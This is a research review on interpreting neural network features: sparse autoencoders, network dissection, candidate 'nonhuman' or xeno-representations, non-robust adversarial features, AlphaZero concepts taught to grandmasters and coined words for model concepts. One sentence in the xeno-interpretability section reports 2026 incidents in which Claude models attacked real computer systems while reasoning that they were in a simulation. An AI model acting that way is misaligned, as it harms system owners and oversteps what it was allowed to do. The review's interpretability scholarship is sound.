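Barez and colleagues list instability as a known failure of sparse autoencoders, because training a second one from different random weights can give different features. The network under study is the same both times, so a feature that appears in only one run probably isn't one of the network's own. It may still describe the network's activity correctly. One run might produce a single feature for dogs and another a feature for each of several breeds, and both would be accurate. But Elhage and colleagues prefer to define a feature as a property that a large enough network would reliably dedicate a unit to. If a feature's appearance depends on the autoencoder's starting weights, finding it is no reason to expect that a larger network would dedicate a unit to it.

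Part of the problem may be the assumption that every feature is a single direction. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* notes recent findings of features with more complicated shapes. A set of single directions could cover such a shape only in pieces, and different runs might divide it differently.

Untrained networks raise a more serious objection. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Heap, Lawson and colleagues titled *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so any features an autoencoder finds there must come from the input. Random weights still turn the same text into the same activity every time, so a feature for "coff" could exist before any training. La Rosa and colleagues likewise got formulas made of common colours when they examined untrained image networks.

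A readable feature is therefore not enough to show what a network has learned. Klotz and colleagues' baseline does not rule out features that an untrained network would also produce, because it randomises only the autoencoder, not the trained network. Ruling them out would require running the whole procedure on an untrained copy of the network and counting only the features that the copy lacks. Suppressing a feature and observing the output, as Ronge and colleagues did, instead tests whether the trained network uses the feature.

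### How many unmatched units superposition explains

Superposition can explain an unmatched unit only if the unit is mixed, and estimates of how many units are mixed differ widely. Mu and Andreas judged 31% of their sample polysemantic, and La Rosa and colleagues about 85%. In the AlexNet layer where 157 of 256 units were unmatched, a 31% share would give about 79 mixed units, so anywhere from none to about half of the unmatched units would be mixed. At 85%, at least 119 of the 157 (76%) would be. Both calculations are this report's own and use shares from other networks. How many unmatched units superposition could explain therefore depends mostly on how strictly one defines a mixture. An unknown part of either share will also be due to accidents of training or ordinary combinations rather than to an excess of features.

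Replacing units with learned features also creates new unmatched cases. At Colin and colleagues' ratio of ten features per dimension, this layer would have 2,560 features. About 94% of them would have to match a concept to leave fewer unmatched than the original 157 (own arithmetic).

Such a high rate is unlikely, because the limits on IoU also apply to features. In most of Colin and colleagues' autoencoders, at most 38 of 7,680 features are active at a time, so the average feature is active on no more than about 0.5% of positions, the same share as in network dissection. Specialised features fire far less often. Suppose dogs cover 1% of the pixels in a dataset and a feature fires on one breed that covers 0.01%. Its IoU with "dog" cannot exceed 0.01, and it will stay unmatched unless the dictionary lists the breed. A feature active on 97% of positions, by contrast, could match only a concept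 that covers at least 3.9% of them (own arithmetic). Unmatched features will therefore include many that are easy to name and others that are useless.

The autoencoder offers a more useful test of a particular unit than a count does. It reconstructs the unit's activity as a weighted sum of the learned features, plus a constant, so a researcher can see which features account for the activity on each image. If most of the activity comes from a few features whose names still fit on new images, the unit is a mixture of familiar concepts. If much of the activity is left over, or comes from features that have no name, the unit is still unexplained.

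## Features that correspond to no human concept

A unit that remains unexplained after all these tests might respond to something that people have no concept for. The strength of that claim depends on what counts as a human concept. For Freiesleben, it is enough that one person uses the concept and can communicate effectively about it. He expects someone who has learned a concept to be able to judge fairly well whether it applies to an object and to perform certain tasks with it, as a child who has learned addition can solve problems she has never seen.

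Under this test, a concept can count as human even if people can't perceive what it refers to. People with ordinary eyesight can't see ultraviolet light, but they can discuss it, so "ultraviolet" is a human concept. The result also depends on when the test is applied. Freiesleben suspects that people 100,000 years ago had rich hunting concepts that nobody understands today. A network that learned one of these would have a nonhuman feature by this definition, even though people once used the concept.

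### Three grades of nonhuman feature

A nonhuman feature is one that a network reliably uses and for which people have no adequate concept. The second half of that definition can mean three different things:

- People could learn the concept from examples, but nobody has.
- A correct description exists, but it is too long for anyone to use.
- People can't learn the concept at all, however someone teaches it.

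A case of the first kind would be interesting but not very mysterious. Trainee radiologists, for example, learn to see things in scans that they had no concept for a year earlier, although their teachers already had those concepts.

Whether a feature belongs to the second kind depends on how long a description of it has to be. The weights describe every unit completely, but for a unit in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 that takes 4,608 numbers for its own filter and about 12.4 million for the earlier layers (own arithmetic). It is an open question how much shorter a description can be and still predict when the unit fires.

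The third kind, a concept that people cannot learn, is the hardest to establish. Failed attempts to teach a concept can make it more plausible that nobody can learn it, but they cannot prove that nobody can. If ten people fail after a week of practice, an eleventh might still succeed, or the same ten might succeed with better examples.

### The argument by elimination

Nobody can recognise a nonhuman feature by looking at it, so the case for one usually proceeds by ruling out everything else:

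1. The unit responds to a stable pattern.
2. The network uses the unit's output.
3. No concept in the dictionary fits the unit.
4. No concept that people could add to the dictionary fits it either.
5. The unit is neither a mixture of several concepts nor a fragment of a feature spread over many units.
6. Therefore, the unit tracks a nonhuman feature.

A low dictionary score supports only premise 3, and only weakly, because the limits on IoU can keep a unit from matching a listed concept that it tracks perfectly. It has no bearing on premises 1 and 2, because even an erratic or unused unit gets a score. It can't support premise 4, which is about concepts that nobody scored. It counts slightly against premise 5, because mixing concepts can lower a unit's best score.

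It is possible to put a limit on how much a low score should change anyone's mind. Let *N* mean that a unit tracks a nonhuman feature and *U* that it is unmatched. By Bayes' rule,

$$
P(N \mid U) = \frac{P(U \mid N)\,P(N)}{P(U)} \le \frac{P(N)}{P(U)}
$$

In MIT CSAIL's AlexNet, 157 of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer are unmatched, so *P(U)* is 61%. Learning that a unit is unmatched can therefore multiply the probability that it is nonhuman by at most 1.63. Someone who expected 5% of the layer's units to be nonhuman before seeing any scores should expect at most about 8% of the unmatched ones to be nonhuman (own arithmetic), so the argument has to rely mostly on its other premises.

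Premise 4 is the hardest to support because it covers concepts that nobody has thought to try. A failed search for a description is some evidence for it, and the evidence is stronger if the search usually succeeds when a description exists. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of the units under study are nonhuman and that a labelling method finds a good description for 80% of the rest. Among the units where the method fails, 36% are nonhuman. Among those where a second, independent method with the same success rate also fails, 74% are. Real methods are far from independent, though. CLIP-Dissect and a human rater looking at the same top images would both miss a unit that responds to the absence of something.

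### Locating a representation without interpreting it

In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) make the most developed case for taking nonhuman features seriously. They write about language models but think the problem applies to learned representations in general. They call everything a model represents and uses *M*, and the part that people can adequately relate to their own concepts *H*. The rest of *M* consists of "xeno-representations", and they ask how researchers could find them.

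The central distinction is between identifying a representation and interpreting it. Researchers have identified a representation when they can locate it in the model, reproduce the conditions that activate it, and consistently change the output by altering it. Interpreting it means saying what it stands for in human terms. Researchers could identify a representation without being able to interpret it, and could refer to it in the meantime by its coordinates or a serial number.

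Pierucci and colleagues propose three criteria for a candidate:

1. Researchers can find the same structure again across a defined set of contexts.
2. Intervening on it changes the model's computation or behaviour.
3. The available methods of interpretation give a weak or unstable account of it, while the structure itself stays stable.

The first two criteria correspond to the first two premises of the argument by elimination, and the paper adds precautions for testing them. Researchers should compare the effect of an intervention with the effect of intervening on matched random directions, and confirm it on data they did not use to find the candidate. They should also not assume that setting a representation to zero removes it, a problem Morcos and colleagues encountered when they ablated image units.

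The third criterion is weaker than the premises it replaces because it requires only that today's methods fail, and they can fail because of their own limitations. If Broden had been the only way to interpret units, the curve detectors in InceptionV1 could have met all three criteria. They respond consistently, later units use them, and any label from Broden would have fit them poorly. Researchers needed a hypothesis about curves and a set of drawings to show that these detectors have an ordinary explanation. Calling a unit that meets the criteria a "candidate" should therefore mean only that it is worth studying further.

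Pierucci and colleagues report no confirmed xeno-representation. They list possible ones, with names such as "echoid" and "syntactic braid", which they describe as hypothetical. An echoid would make words far apart in a text more likely to share a spelling feature, and they acknowledge that this pattern is easy to describe in full. They also discuss incidents from 2026 in which Claude models attacked real computer systems while reasoning that they were in a simulation, but they decline to treat these as evidence of a xeno-representation.

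### Why searches keep finding human concepts

Pierucci and colleagues argue that if nonhuman features exist, nobody has found a clear example because researchers have mostly looked for the familiar. They compare the problem to Fermi's question about why nobody has met any aliens. A probe, a small classifier trained on a layer's activity, needs labels for the property it should detect, and network dissection needs a predefined dictionary of concepts. Even with methods that start without labels, such as sparse autoencoders, researchers usually count the method as successful when someone can give the results a readable name.

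Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) has the same limitation. Researchers use it to find the direction in a layer that separates images with a concept from images without it. Freiesleben points out that TCAV can't reveal which nonhuman concepts a network relies on, because the researcher would first have to supply examples of them.

This is a good reason not to conclude much from the lack of examples. It applies less to network dissection than to the other methods, because network dissection starts from the network's own units and shows which ones match no concept, though it offers no way to interpret them. The argument is also no basis for estimating how many nonhuman features a less biased search would find, and there could be none.

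### The cardinality argument

Pierucci and colleagues also argue mathematically that a model could make more distinctions than people can describe. Let *Z* be the set of a layer's possible internal states. A distinction separates the states that have some property from those that lack it, so a property is a subset of *Z*. A description is a finite string of symbols from some alphabet, so all possible descriptions, however long, can be listed and numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

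If activations can take any real value, *Z* is infinite. Cantor proved that the subsets of an infinite set can't be numbered 1, 2, 3, and so on, as finite descriptions can. There are therefore more properties than finite descriptions, so some properties have no finite description.

Real networks store numbers with limited precision, so *Z* is finite. A layer with *N* possible states has 2<sup>*N*</sup> properties, and each can be described by a finite list of the states that have it, though the list may be very long. Thirty units that can each be on or off have about 1.07 billion states. Specifying a typical property of those states takes about 1.07 billion bits, or 134 million characters at eight bits each (own arithmetic).

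However, almost none of these properties have anything to do with what a network does. A subset picked at random from a billion states is a property in this sense, even if no part of the network responds to it. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that most such properties are arbitrary cuts, accidental correlations or noise, and they say that whether a trained model represents anything beyond human concepts is an empirical question.

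The counting argument is even less informative about single units than its proponents concede. One of their examples of a describable property is that a certain direction exceeds a threshold. By that standard, "unit 7 is above its threshold" is a short description of a property, and every unit in every network has one like it, so no unit's firing is a property that lacks a finite description. If a unit is nonhuman, it is because people don't understand what in the photographs makes it fire, and counting subsets can't determine whether they do.

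### Predictive patterns that people don't notice

The best experimental evidence that networks use patterns people overlook comes from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) argues that the alterations work because they change patterns that really help predict the class.

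They define a feature as any function *f* that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of zero. With two classes, written as *y* = 1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the class:

$$
\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho \quad \text{for some } \rho > 0
$$

It is robustly useful if this remains true after an adversary has made the worst permitted change δ to each image:

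$$
\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\,\inf_{\delta} \; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Bigr] \ge \gamma \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 0
$$

A useful, non-robust feature predicts the class in ordinary photographs, but a small change to the photograph can reverse the prediction.

To test whether such features are enough to learn from, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which the labels did not match what a person would see in the pictures. For each photograph, they chose a different class as a target, altered the pixels very slightly until an ordinary classifier assigned the photograph to that class, and gave it the target's label. A picture might still look like a dog but be labelled "cat". They then trained a new classifier on these pictures and tested it on normal photographs with correct labels.

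In one version, the target was random, so the visible content was nearly useless for predicting the label. In a harder version, each class had a fixed target, so all the dogs might be labeled "cat". A classifier that learned from the visible content would then systematically mislabel normal photographs.

| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a restricted version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
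| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered toward a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered toward a fixed wrong class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would give 10% accuracy. Even in the harder version, the classifier did much better than that on photographs it had never seen. The alterations must have contained patterns that also occur in normal photographs and help to identify their classes. Ilyas and colleagues note that traces of visible features could account for a small part of the accuracy in the random version. Such traces can't explain the result with fixed targets, where visible features would have lowered the score.

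These patterns occur in more than one network. When Ilyas and colleagues trained five other architectures on images altered to fool a ResNet-50, the architectures that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. One would expect this if different networks pick up the same patterns from the photographs.

These results support the claim that networks use patterns that people miss, but they don't show whether any single unit detects those patterns, or whether such a unit would match no concept in the dictionary. A feature in this framework can be any function of the image, and the alterations act on the network's final output. In a related experiment, Ilyas and colleagues treated the activations of the layer before the output as the network's features, but they matched the whole layer at once.

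### Whether non-robust features are nonhuman

Ilyas and colleagues describe these features as "brittle and (thus) incomprehensible to humans". The "thus" is doubtful, because a pattern can be too faint to see and still be easy to understand.

A useful but non-robust feature can still match an ordinary human concept, such as a checkerboard, as in this example (invented numbers, own arithmetic). Suppose there are two classes of CIFAR-10-sized images, each made of 3,072 numbers from 0 to 255. Every image in the first class contains a faint checkerboard that raises half of the numbers by 2 and lowers the other half by 2, and every image in the second class contains its reverse. People wouldn't notice the pattern, but a network can detect it by adding up the numbers on the squares raised in the first class and subtracting the rest. The checkerboard contributes 6,144 to the total in the first class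 and −6,144 in the second. If everything else in the image varies independently, with a standard deviation of 50 per number, it typically shifts the total by only about 2,770 in either direction, so the sign of the total gives the right class about 98.7% of the time. The feature is non-robust because an adversary who may change each number by up to 4 can swap one checkerboard for the other.

A person could verify this explanation by increasing the contrast. Real non-robust features need not be so simple. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), which disputes the original interpretation, describes them as noise-like and meaningless to people, whereas robust features have recognisable edges and colour combinations. But this describes only their appearance, and a pattern that looks like noise may still have a short explanation.

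There are several reasons to think that many of these features are less foreign than they appear. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) separates non-robust features into two types. Some are small patterns that look meaningless alone but go together with features people recognise. Others are artefacts of the dataset, unrelated to recognisable features. The fine texture of fur might be an example of the first type, since it could help to identify a cat even where it is too faint to see (this example is not from the paper).

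People can also partly anticipate the networks' mistakes. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, cites an experiment by Zhou and Firestone that showed people nonsense images that networks classify with confidence. Asked to guess the computer's label for each image, people chose correctly at rates well above chance for most of the images. Buckner also cites a study in which altered images fooled people who saw them only briefly.

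Freiesleben thinks Ilyas and colleagues have shown that networks learn nonhuman as well as human concepts. His example is a texture typical of sweaters, which predicts the class "sweater" well although people rely on other features. But most people know what knitted wool looks like, so they have the concept even though they don't need it to recognise a sweater. By his own test, a concept is human if anyone uses it and can communicate about it, even if people don't use it for the same task as the network, so the sweater texture counts as human. Some of what looks like nonhuman perception may be the use of familiar cues that people don't usually rely on for that task.

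Some adversarial examples don't depend on a predictive pattern, and Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers have constructed such examples. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls them "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in a particular set of weights. A network's surprising response to an altered image is therefore not enough to show that the network is using a feature.

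### Comparisons between networks and brains

If networks and brains represent images in similar ways, nonhuman features should be fairly rare. Buckner cites studies that compared activity in the intermediate layers of vision networks with recordings from the visual cortex of monkeys. The networks and the cortex seemed to recover the same kinds of features at comparable depths. But according to research by Bowers and colleagues, which Freiesleben cites, networks differ from brains in relying more on complex textures than on shape, and more on local shape than on overall shape. A nonhuman feature therefore seems more likely to be a texture that is hard to describe than an unfamiliar kind of object.

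Both comparisons are too coarse to classify single units, because a layer as a whole can resemble visual cortex even if a few dozen of its units have no counterpart there.

Pierucci and colleagues mention a hypothesis that would be more useful. Under this hypothesis, features shared by independently trained networks are especially likely to align with human brain responses, whereas features found in only one network need not. If this is right, it is a problem for the argument by elimination, because a unit that recurs in many networks satisfies the stability premise very well but is also more likely to match a concept that people have or could learn. Pierucci and colleagues add that the link isn't guaranteed, since two networks could share a distinction that people can't describe.

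### Artefacts and stand-ins

Buckner argues that a stable, useful unit that fits no human concept may still not track a real property of the photographed objects. Researchers often sort a network's features into signal and noise, but he adds a third category, artefacts, which are useful for prediction but are not properties of the object that anyone wants to track.

One of his examples is lens flare, the bright spots and streaks that a strong light can leave on a photograph. A flare contains information about the light's position and intensity, so it can help with prediction. But the streaks come from the camera's optics as much as from the scene. Photographers know how flares arise, so they aren't fooled.

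A unit could respond to something that the network itself introduces. For example, convolutional networks often surround the image with zeros so that the filters can be applied at its edges, and a unit might respond to the boundary between the zeros and the photograph. It would do so in every image, and later layers might use its output to locate things. A dictionary of objects and textures would not include this boundary, but someone who knew the architecture could explain it in a sentence. No premise in the argument by elimination rules out this possibility.

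Buckner also warns against dismissing a feature as an artefact because people can't perceive it. Many birds have an extra type of colour receptor and see strong contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dark to most people. The contrasts are there all the same, and a biologist who ignored them could misunderstand a mating display. He suggests two ways to distinguish real features from artefacts:

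- Researchers can analyse the same data with very different methods. A feature that keeps appearing is less likely to be a product of any one of them. This works only if they vary the right thing, so retraining an AlexNet from new starting weights would not expose an artefact of padding, because every copy pads its images the same way.
- They can intervene on the feature in the world. Buckner once had migraine auras whenever he cycled through a certain forest, so an aura predicted the forest perfectly. But treating the aura with medication would change nothing about the trees.

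Ablation intervenes in the network rather than in the world. If removing a unit lowers accuracy, the network was using that unit, but it could have been using an artefact. Buckner notes that whether something counts as an artefact also depends on one's purpose. Lens flares can be artefacts, for example, but the director J.J. Abrams wanted them in his first *Star Trek* film.

Freiesleben summarises a different reading by another philosopher, Florian Boge, who argues that networks develop "functional concept proxies" rather than learning concepts. A proxy plays a concept's inferential role in certain contexts but doesn't capture its meaning or its relations to other concepts. A possible example, which Freiesleben mentions but doesn't connect with Boge, is a network that learns to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. The network can use snow in place of the concept "wolf"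 as long as the wolves stand in snow.

Network dissection could miss the concept that a proxy stands in for. A unit that stands in for "wolf" by firing on snow would match "snow". A unit that stands in for "kitchen" by firing on handles, tiles and shiny edges might match nothing, even though the network uses it much as people use the concept "kitchen". It would be wrong to call that unit a kitchen detector or to infer that it represents a new concept. Boge does think, however, that networks can develop proxies for meaningful scientific concepts that people have not learned and may have no access to. Like Buckner, he bases this on the results of Ilyas and colleagues, so his claim depends on how one interprets non-robust features.

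### Chess concepts taught to grandmasters

People have learned at least a few machine concepts that seemed new to them. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for such concepts in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Because it was not trained on human games, its concepts did not have to come from human players.

They define a concept as a unit of knowledge, meaning something useful for a task and free of irrelevant detail. They assume that AlphaZero represents each concept as a direction in one of its layers. To find the direction *v*, they solve

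$$
\min \|v\|_1 \quad \text{subject to the concept's constraints}
$$

Schut and colleagues minimise the sum of the absolute values of the weights in *v*, which tends to make many of them zero. Some concepts are static and apply to a single position. Others are dynamic and motivate a sequence of moves, so the researchers use AlphaZero's search through possible continuations as well as its network.

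They then filtered the concepts for novelty and teachability. A concept counted as novel if it contained information found in the layer's activity on AlphaZero's games but not in its activity on human games. It counted as teachable if it helped another AI agent with no prior knowledge of the concept perform a related task. They made chess puzzles from the remaining concepts for four grandmasters, all of whom had won a world title.

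The grandmasters first solved puzzles without help. They then studied AlphaZero's moves in positions that illustrated the concept. Afterwards, all four were better at finding the moves AlphaZero chose. In one position, most players would capture with a rook on the side of the board where the fighting is. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to the first rank so that its pieces can regroup on the other side. The players' comments suggested that they understood and appreciated such plans.

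This is the clearest evidence that a concept can be new to people and still learnable, but it is limited. Only four players took part. They were tested before and after studying the examples, so practice could account for some of their improvement. Schut and colleagues also discarded every concept that failed the teachability test. That test used an AI agent, but it probably removed many of the concepts that would have been hardest for people too. The study therefore can't show what share of AlphaZero's unfamiliar concepts people could learn.

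It is also unclear how new the concepts are. Schut and colleagues report that the concepts often combine known chess concepts in ways that depart from traditional principles. Pierucci and colleagues would probably not count that as nonhuman, because they regard new combinations of familiar ideas, such as the mermaid and the centaur, as accessible to people. But a combination can be unfamiliar even if its parts are familiar. The grandmasters presumably knew the parts already, yet they improved after studying the examples.

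As with non-robust features, the evidence is not about single units. The penalty on the weights favours directions that involve few units, but the method does not reduce them to one. Someone who scored AlphaZero's units one at a time against a dictionary of chess terms might find many unmatched units without learning which of them contributed to the concepts that the grandmasters learned.

### New words for machine concepts

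The grandmasters learned from positions and moves, so nobody had to name the concepts they were learning. A name would make a new concept easier to discuss with other people. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose coining words for concepts that machines have and people lack, and for human concepts that people want machines to follow. They assume, rather than show, that machines and people divide up the world differently.

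Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim think a new word for a model's concept also protects researchers from seeing what they expect to see. In 2017, OpenAI found a neuron in a language model whose activity corresponded fairly well to whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". They would rather label its concept sentiment<sub>M</sub>, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has worked out. Such labels would also help with image units that have been matched to human concepts. For example, GoogLeNet's airplane unit also responds to white ellipsoids, which the label airplane<sub>M</sub> would allow for.

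Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim agree that ordinary language may be able to describe any concept, but they argue for new words because long, cumbersome descriptions are impractical. Without the word "house", people would have to explain the idea every time and could not build on it to get "houseboat" or "courthouse". This argument concerns the second grade of nonhuman feature, where the description is too long to use. It does not suggest that any machine concept is beyond human learning. They also stress that a useful new word has to refer to something just outside people's current understanding, which someone could learn with guidance.

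Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen once machines surpass people, because superhuman systems will rely on ideas that people have not had. This is their reply to the objection that the gap will close by itself as models improve. Their example is the 37th move of the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol in 2016, which surprised expert players. They say that the general idea behind the move, if there was one, is still not understood.

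They also tried the proposal on a language model, which turns each word into a list of numbers called an embedding. They added new words and trained only those words' embeddings, leaving the model's other weights unchanged. One new word controlled the length of the model's answers, and another made them more varied. A third stood for answers the model rates as good, so using it in a prompt gave some indication of what those answers are like.

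In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested the method more widely. They trained new words on examples of concepts such as flattery, incorrect answers and text length, and the words controlled how the model wrote. They then prompted the model to explain what each word meant. For the word trained on incorrect answers, its output described "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers".

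A plausible definition may still be wrong, so the researchers also tested the model's explanations of the new word. In this test, which they call plug-in evaluation, they replaced the new word in the prompt with its explanation and measured whether this produced the same behaviour. If it did, the explanation captured at least part of what the word does. The test resembles checking an image label on newly generated pictures, except that it measures the whole model's output instead of one unit's activation.

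Some explanations contained what Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues call machine-only synonyms, words that seem unrelated to people but cause similar behaviour in the model. These are the closest examples in this research of a grouping that only the model makes. They could reflect a real similarity in how the model uses the words or be accidents, like the adversarial bugs in image classifiers. Testing whether separately trained models treat the same words as synonyms would help distinguish these possibilities.

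The flattery, accuracy and length experiments mainly test the easier half of the proposal, which is teaching the model concepts that the researchers already understand. Teaching people a concept that only the model has is harder, and a new word alone is not enough. For example, someone could add an entry to Broden for "whatever makes unit 37 fire" and label every image accordingly. The unit would then match the entry perfectly, but people would not understand the unit any better.

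Researchers could test whether people can learn the pattern an unmatched unit responds to by teaching it much as Schut and colleagues taught chess concepts. Participants would see images, guess where the unit fires, find out whether they were right and try again with new images. A second group would do the same with a random mixture of unmatched units, to show how well people can learn an arbitrary pattern. If the first group learned to predict its unit much better than the second group learned to predict its mixture, and could then explain the pattern to newcomers, the concept would pass Freiesleben's test and would no longer be nonhuman.

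People may need little teaching to predict many units. In the study that Colin and colleagues re-examined, participants could often predict a ResNet-50 unit after seeing a few examples, although the published results don't separate units that match a dictionary concept from those that don't. Units that people still couldn't predict after long practice would be the best candidates for the stronger grades, if other tests had shown that the network uses them and that they are neither mixtures nor artefacts.
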